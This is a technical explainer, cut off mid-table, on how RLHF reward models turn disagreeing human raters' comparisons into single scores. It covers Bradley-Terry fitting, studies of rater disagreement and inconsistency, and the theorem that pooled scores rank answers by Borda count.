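# How reward models represent and separate the preferences of several human raters

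## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements, usually comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can specify it. For example, most people can say which of two explanations or poems they prefer, but few could write down what makes an explanation clear or a poem good.

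The raters who supply the comparisons often disagree, but a standard reward model still gives each answer a single score. It is not obvious what that score represents when the raters are split.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, learning from preferences mostly shapes style and other subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people can have different preferences about these qualities.

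### Collecting the comparisons

A much-copied example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the result reflected a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values at large.

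Other projects use different rating scales. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert contrasts an eight-point scale for Anthropic's early Claude models, which forced raters to prefer one answer, with a five-point scale that allows ties. Almost everyone then reduces the result to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training. When several raters have judged the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats reward models as a kind of voting system. The training data therefore usually omits how strong each preference was and who held it.

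### The Bradley-Terry model

The network is a language model with one small added layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open set of human preference data, describes such reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion adjustable weights. It also describes a newer design, the generative reward model, which first writes a critique of the answer and then derives the score from the critique.

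To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. The score of answer A is r(x, A), and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73 per cent, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95 per cent. A's score minus B's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

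Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

L(θ) = − average over D of ln σ( r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r) )

The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, r_θ for the score the network produces with them, and D for the data set of comparisons. In each comparison, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. A comparison contributes 0.69 to the average if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. The training program changes θ in small steps to lower the average.

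Scores enter both formulas only as differences, and this limits what comparisons can establish. Add the same constant c to every score for a prompt:

[ r(x, A) + c ] − [ r(x, B) + c ] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparison data would determine it, but the absolute level of the scores is not. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero.

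### From the score to a language model

Once the reward model is ready, developers adjust the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y is an answer that the language model produces and π is that model, regarded as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The term π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in its training data, and a language model free to chase high scores would soon leave that territory.

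The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels out, so the undetermined level of the scores doesn't affect these probabilities either.

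*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the language model's implicit reward, β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which equals an answer's score up to a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this expression in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss.

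### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B, and that 60 choose A. Write d for the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average loss on this pair is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d), and it is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. The fitted gap is therefore

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

(A real network shares its weights across many prompts and sees few labels for each pair, so it will only approximate this value.)

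A score gap of 0.41 between A and B could come from a divided population, in which 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or from uniformly hesitant raters, each 60 per cent likely to choose A on any given occasion. The expected counts are the same in both cases, so the loss and the fitted gap are the same too, and nobody can tell from the gap which kind of population produced it. DPO has the same limitation because it fits its implicit reward with the same loss.

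Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result and add the possibility that some raters have no preference and pick at random because they have to give an answer. If 20 people prefer A and 80 pick at random, A again gets about 60 votes. The table applies their formulas to the example.

| Population | Expected votes for A | Fitted gap | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with himself |
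|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 60 firmly for A, 40 firmly for B | 60 | 0.41 | 48% | 0% |
| Hesitant: everyone 60% likely to choose A | 60 | 0.41 | 48% | 48% |
| Largely indifferent: 20 for A, 80 tossing a coin | 60 | 0.41 | 48% | 40% |

Only the last column distinguishes the three populations, and a developer can fill it in only by asking the same rater the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers can use such repeats to identify lasting disagreement between people, and a "no preference" button to identify the share of raters who have no preference. With only anonymous forced choices, any statistical test between two populations that produce the same votes will be wrong at least half the time on one of them. These results are theorems, which the researchers checked on synthetic data built to match. They also assume that a rater's second answer is independent of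 the first, given the rater's stable preference. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would look more decided than they are.

Which population is the real one matters because training the language model can magnify a small gap. Under the formula for π*, training multiplies the odds of producing A over B by e^(0.41/β). If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up choosing A over B 60 per cent of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters' split, and more than 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. The outcome with β = 0.1 is reasonable for hesitant raters, since everyone leans slightly towards A, but in the divided population it means that 40 people out of 100 almost always get the answer they rejected.

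Majority voting before training makes matters worse because it gives a 60–40 split in favor of A the same label as a unanimous vote for A. When A always wins a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, however wide it already is.

### Hidden context

In the divided population, the reward model is not told which rater made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a comparison but is not given to the reward model. They write a person's valuation of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. Because z is not an input to the reward model, the model has to fit choices averaged over all the values of z in the data.

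Hidden context can come from more than differences between raters. Raters may have information the model lacks, such as the day of the week. A developer may merge comparisons made under different instructions, as in an Anthropic data set where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Momentary lapses and inconsistencies also count, because Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noise in a person's judgement as another hidden variable. By this definition, the 60/40 vote involves hidden context whichever population produced it. In practice, a developer can record and reuse a rater's identity, but mostly cannot do the same for a passing mood.

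Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. It learns from customers' feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else. If 80 per cent are well off and all choose the other material, while the remaining 20 per cent choose the grant, the fitted score for mentioning the grant is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, lower. The gap would be the same even if the poorer pupils could not afford college without the grant, because a forced choice records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers also prove that when there are more than two answers, the single score ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average rate of winning.

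### Three ways to represent several raters

A *pooled* reward model is the standard kind described so far. It trains on everyone's comparisons together and gives each answer one score, so the same gap of 0.41 applies to all 100 people in the divided population. Its training data need only include a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt.

A *distributional* reward model outputs a range of possible scores for an answer. Ideally, the ranges for A and B would be wide and overlapping where raters are divided. This would show that the average hides a disagreement, but not which raters are on which side. The training data must preserve conflicting choices, preferably from several raters on the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained their model on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed theirs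 for comparisons that don't identify the rater. With such data, the 60/40 problem returns, and how much of the spread counts as lasting disagreement depends partly on what the designers assume about noise.

A *rater-conditioned* reward model also takes information about the person as input, often a rater vector, a short list of numbers that represents that person's preferences. The same answer can then score differently for different people, so A can score higher for 60 of them and B for the other 40. This kind of model needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, plus some information about each new user, such as a few of their choices. The record can be useful even if no question is repeated, because someone who has picked the shorter answer on nine prompts will probably do so on the tenth, and such a pattern is hard to explain by chance. *Large Language Models Should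 Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach. Its recommended techniques include sorting raters into a few underlying types and choosing questions that quickly identify a new user's type.

All three designs leave open whether a divided vote shows that somebody is wrong. Some of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues catalogued involve errors that one rater caught and another missed. Others, such as some over creative writing, come down to taste. Linguists and philosophers have long studied the second kind of dispute through words such as "tasty" and "fun". When one person calls a dish tasty and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other, but neither has to be mistaken. A theory of "tasty" has to specify whether the word describes the dish alone or the dish relative to the taste of a particular person (the "judge", in some theories).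 The designer of a reward model similarly has to decide whether a score should depend on the answer alone or also on the rater.

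## Observed disagreement among raters

Studies that examine each rater's labels, rather than only the majority label, show that raters often disagree. It is harder to establish how much of this disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

### How often raters disagree, and over what

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two existing data sets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, either declaring a tie or marking their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers in a pair as that rater's preference. The released HelpSteer2 labels cover about 12,000 pairs, including some highly contested ones that the earlier public version left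 out.

The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divided. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These last two figures are better evidence of real disagreement, because one mistaken click can split a group that otherwise agrees. If four raters all prefer answer A but each clicks the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, they will fail to agree on about 34 per cent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). The share of split pairs also rises with the number of raters per pair.

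Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each data set on which raters disagreed and drew up ten categories of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 more pairs from each set, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
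|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How cautious to be | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the system should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
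| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Mistakes by the language model (the "errors" in the table) played no part in 86 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 76 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so such a difference may not explain the disagreement. They also had no category for raters who misclicked or chose at random.

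Labels can differ for at least four reasons. A rater may make an *error*, such as overlooking a false statement. *Vague instructions* may lead raters to answer different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. A rater may give an *unstable answer* and choose differently next week. Finally, raters may have *stable differences in taste*. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes a simpler distinction between errors, such as slips of attention, and "human label variation", which covers every plausible difference. The finer division matters for a reward model because only stable differences carry over to the next prompt. The ten categories cannot isolate these stable differences, because a rater who preferred the longer answer today might prefer the shorter one tomorrow.

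### What reward models predict on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the two data sets, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from labels merged across raters. On pairs where the raters agreed, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The average gap was 1.34 points where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 where most raters saw a tie. The model therefore scored strongly contested pairs more like pairs where raters agreed than like ties.

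The researchers then checked whether a small score gap could at least signal disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance. Bradley-Terry reward models reached 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2 when trained on majority labels, and 0.44 and 0.49 when trained on every rater's label. In principle, a model fitted to all the labels should give a 60–40 pair a smaller gap than a unanimous one, but with only a few labels per pair, these models apparently did not learn to recognise contested pairs from the text.

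A distributional reward model was better at identifying pairs that divided raters. It predicted a mean and a variance for each answer's score and learned from the strength of every rater's preference. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. A second design, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2, so it would still rank a divided pair as less divided than an agreed one about a third of the time.

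Language models used as automatic evaluators also picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one such evaluator did so for 73.8 per cent of the divided pairs and 73.1 per cent of the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test set built from real requests. For 21 of these prompts, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's evaluator chose the complying answer every time.

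### Disagreement that similar answers hide

Raters can only express disagreement about the answers they are shown. For example, two grieving people might ask a chatbot for help, one wanting an answer that speaks to their faith and the other wanting a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the labels will not record this difference.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how much variety the usual candidate answers leave out. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default. The values came from two dimensions of the international World Values Survey: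 traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

In every country, most people's average preferences lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, and the English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. These answers matched only 41 per cent of the participants' preference scores. When a model generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

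The wider choice also affected what a language model could learn. GPT-4o acted as a simulated rater that always favoured one of the four values, and the researchers trained other models on its choices. The trained models expressed the value better than the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the candidates were deliberately varied, but only about as often as expected by chance when the candidates were generated independently.

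Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, an open data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters split much more clearly than with MultiPref's four raters. The median rater made 67 comparisons, enough to look for patterns within one person's choices. But the answers were written to differ in values, so disagreement in Community Alignment does not estimate how often people disagree over ordinary chatbot answers.

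### Asking the same rater twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information and the other without. Ten of the raters returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better".

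These figures come from only ten people. A move from a preference to "about the same" also counts as a failure to repeat, so fewer than 32 per cent of the choices may have reversed. Still, people repeated their slight preferences not much more often than chance would predict. The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to train and test their reward model.

Other kinds of labelling show similar instability. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), however, annotators differed more from one another than from their earlier selves, as one would expect if some disagreement between people is stable. Six annotators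 labelled some of their images again after five months, and their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. The memory study doesn't allow this comparison, because each participant judged answers to different queries.

### Non-attitudes and harm ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference. They take the idea of a *non-attitude* from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

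Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts rated by the same person in two existing data sets: PRISM, in which 1,500 people from many countries scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. They measured similarity using a language model's numerical representations of the prompts. They counted a person as inconsistent on a pair if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. People were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

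The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so raters could be right to score those prompts differently. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

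Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same prompt and answer. They classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes, including one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same exchange of greetings. They attributed another 32 per cent to preferences constructed on the spot. For instance, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are across PRISM. They also assigned the categories from the content, without asking the raters.

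Their most consequential result is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also write in the abstract that filtering moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but in their analysis 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

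The consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, so inconsistency did not average out. But this doesn't establish that their judgments are better, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has much less room for a gap of 15 points than someone who uses the whole scale. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove lenient raters who hold a settled minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

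### Styles of judging

The largest study of individual raters is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Prolific sells researchers and AI developers access to paid participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that knowing more about raters is worthwhile. The study covers 23,707 people in Britain and the United States and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, collected up to June 2026. Each participant talked to two anonymous language models about a topic of their choice, compared them on four qualities, including task performance and trust, and named an overall winner.

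Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversations, using features such as length, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66 per cent. Having a language model compare the answers directly changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even with the rater's past reasoning as a guide. Sorting raters into hidden types made no difference.

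Unstable choices could account for much of this limit. Suppose people repeated their choices 68 per cent of the time, as in the memory study, and each choice was an independent draw from fixed probabilities. If they were certain about 36 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest, no predictor could be right more than 68 per cent of the time. If they instead chose their favoured answer with 80 per cent probability on every pair, a perfect predictor would be right 80 per cent of the time. The memory study was too small and too different from HUMAINE to show which case is closer to it. Prolific acknowledges that it has not run the test–retest study needed to separate instability from preferences that its methods cannot detect.

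In its report, Prolific also argues for the ceiling by noting that a single underlying factor explains 65 per cent of the variation in participants' ratings, close to the 66 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities, and guessing alone gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

Prolific found more regularity in *how* people judged. In about 42 per cent of votes, the overall winner also won on nearly all the qualities. In 41 per cent, it won on some and tied on the rest, and in 17 per cent it lost on at least one. Prolific divided these groups into finer patterns. Among 9,681 people who made two or more comparisons, a person's pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. A person's past votes also helped to predict whether they would choose a winner or declare a tie.

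This is evidence of a stable personal trait, but not necessarily of taste in answers, because a person who habitually ticks the same side of every question would also have a recurring style. Because participants judged their own conversations, the study also cannot show directly how often two people disagree about the same pair.

Prolific's detailed results show that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1 per cent of the variation in how much participants wrote in optional comments, though its summary applies that figure to how people judge. For judging styles, Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Small tendencies can still add up across a large group, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

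*Who and What?* (2026), which is independent of Prolific, also attributes much of the variation in labels to how individual annotators react to particular texts, more than to their characteristics alone. But the pattern depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite studies linking political and racial attitudes to judgements of toxic language. Demographic data may therefore help predict ratings on some contested subjects but be of little use in predicting who prefers a shorter answer.

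### Designs that separate the four sources

Each source of differing labels leaves a different trace, so no single check detects all of them.

| Source | If the same rater repeats the question | A design that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater often corrects it | Test questions with a known answer; a review of labels and reasons |
| Vague instructions | The answer usually stays the same | Randomly assigned versions of the instructions; interviews about what raters understood |
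| Unstable answers | The answer often changes | Identical questions after a delay, in reversed order; a "no preference" option |
| Stable differences in taste | The answer usually stays the same | Several raters on the same pairs, under clear instructions, with repeats |

Asking the same rater to judge an item again cannot show whether raters disagree because the instructions are vague or because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent. If clearer instructions make the disagreement disappear, the wording probably caused it. Developers could then fix the instructions and would have no reason to build a separate score for each rater.

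*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a review procedure for identifying errors. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained their labels, then assessed their own and one another's explanations. Fewer items had more than one acceptable label after this review, although some real variation remained. Reviewing preferences this way is riskier because people's explanations can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices, but secretly showed them the rejected answer on some of the explanation pages. They failed to notice 91 per cent of 200 such swaps, and some justified the answer they had rejected. The original choices may have been sound, since the swap came afterwards, but a written explanation is poor evidence of why someone made a choice.

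*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines several checks on ratings of how similar two answers are. Annotators rated some pairs in common, rated some again in reversed order after a delay, and received pairs of identical answers as an attention check. They gave the identical answers the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. When raters share enough items, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from difficult items and how much from the raters. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), both ambiguous items and stable tendencies of individual annotators contributed to the variation.

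Few preference data sets allow this kind of analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because, in more widely used data sets, the same person seldom rates the same answer twice.

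## Mathematical results on giving many raters one score

Even if every rater's preferences were stable and nobody misclicked, a pooled reward model would still have to turn conflicting choices into one score per answer. The Bradley-Terry loss effectively does this with an old voting rule.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers to a prompt by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against each other answer, averaged over those answers.

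The theorem makes three assumptions. The data are unlimited, so the win rates p(a, b) are exact. Every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Each answer can receive any score, whereas a real network computes all its scores with the same weights.

The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest, so that no small change to any score reduces it. For comparisons between a and b, the slope of the loss with respect to r(a) is the predicted win rate minus the actual one, σ( r(a) − r(b) ) − p(a, b). These slopes must add up to zero over all of a's rivals, which gives

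Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ p(a, b), summing over every b other than a

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's average win rate, but not necessarily its record against any particular rival. To get the ranking, add one half to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left side becomes f( r(a) ), where f(t) is the sum of σ( t − r(b) ) over all the answers. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises with t. An answer therefore has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate. (Sometimes no finite scores minimise the loss, for instance when one answer wins every comparison. The theorem then applies to a loss with a small penalty on large scores.)

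The equation is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model. The later theorem drops that assumption, so it also covers raters who disagree.

### Five raters and three answers

Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If C's score is set at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model ranks B first.

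| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The two predictions for A are each wrong by 18 points, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in A's average. No three scores could match all the data. A 60 per cent win rate requires a score gap of 0.41, so A would have to score 0.41 above both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, although every rater prefers B to C.

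Whether B deserves first place is debatable. A is the first choice of three of the five raters but the last choice of the other two, while B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and cite the classic complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. But the prediction that A beats B only 42 per cent of the time is false for these raters, since 60 per cent of them prefer A. Later training can magnify the error. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the language model would give answer B about 95 per cent of the time.

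The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for answers drawn with unequal frequencies, where an answer's Borda count is its win rate against a randomly drawn rival. In the example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. If the developer drops C, A leads B by 0.41, the gap that a 60–40 vote implies. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. A batch of reworded copies of C would lift B above A even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

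### Borda count and average utility

Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A rater who finds the top answer slightly better than the next therefore has as much influence as one who finds it far better.

In the Pell Grant case, 80 per cent of the chatbot's users are well off. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each well-off pupil's utility by 1 unit and raises each poorer pupil's by 10. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but Borda count still favours leaving it out, by 0.8 to 0.2. If the poorer pupils gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.4, but all the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always rank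 answers by average utility from such comparisons alone.

Fitting a model to numerical utilities would recover their average. But the developer would need ratings on a scale that means the same thing to everyone, and raters could gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count and average utility do agree under certain conditions. Split a person's utility for an answer into the population average and a personal deviation:

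u(a, z) = ū(a) + ε(a)

where z is again the hidden context. The two orders match if the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and if two deviations have some chance of being almost equal. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. If a has a higher average than b, then a faces the same spread of luck from a better starting point, so it beats any third answer at least as often as b does.

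Momentary lapses of judgement may well behave like this, but lasting differences in taste usually don't. Someone who dislikes long answers will mark all of them down, so the deviations are not independent. In the Pell Grant case, reactions to the grant also vary far more than reactions to the alternative.

A pooled model can fail to rank answers by average utility even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In a counterexample from the same paper, answer a is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. Answer b is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the rest, and answer c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most people prefer the answer with the higher average in each pair. The pooled model ranks b above a because 90 per cent of people prefer b to c, while only 60 per cent prefer a to c.

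### When raters gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the five-rater example, suppose that two of the three raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B. B then beats C by only 3 votes to 2, so B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and A takes first place with an unchanged 0.6.

The trick can backfire. If all three of A's supporters rank C above B, the other two raters can respond by ranking the answers C, B, A. Then C has an average win rate of 0.7 and comes first, although all five raters really prefer B to C.

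To gain from lying, a rater needs some idea of the competing answers and how other people will vote. Paid contractors who see one pair at a time rarely have that knowledge or much reason to use it, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have both.

### Linear scores and unanimous preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, uses conditions called axioms to evaluate voting rules. Two of them recur in work on reward models. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the same whenever more than half of the raters prefer one answer to the other. The majority axiom doesn't apply if majority preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because no ranking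 could match them all.

The result in the five-rater example violates pairwise majority consistency, since most raters prefer A to B. It satisfies Pareto optimality, as Borda count always does when each rater has a consistent ranking. This guarantee can fail when the scores are restricted.

A common restriction is that the score must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of features of the answer. Suppose the only feature is length, and every rater likes a two-paragraph answer best, then three paragraphs, then one. A linear score has to put either the longest or the shortest answer first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.76 points per paragraph, so three paragraphs score higher than two, even though every rater prefers two.

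Here no linear score could have satisfied the raters. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that training can miss an acceptable score even when one exists. In their setting, each rater's own preferences are linear, so any one rater's weights would respect every unanimous preference. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters like long answers and 20 per cent like short ones, and that all of them prefer the clearer of two equally long answers. Out of every 41 comparisons, the raters see:

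| Comparisons | Difference between the answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One page longer, equally clear | 80% choose the longer |
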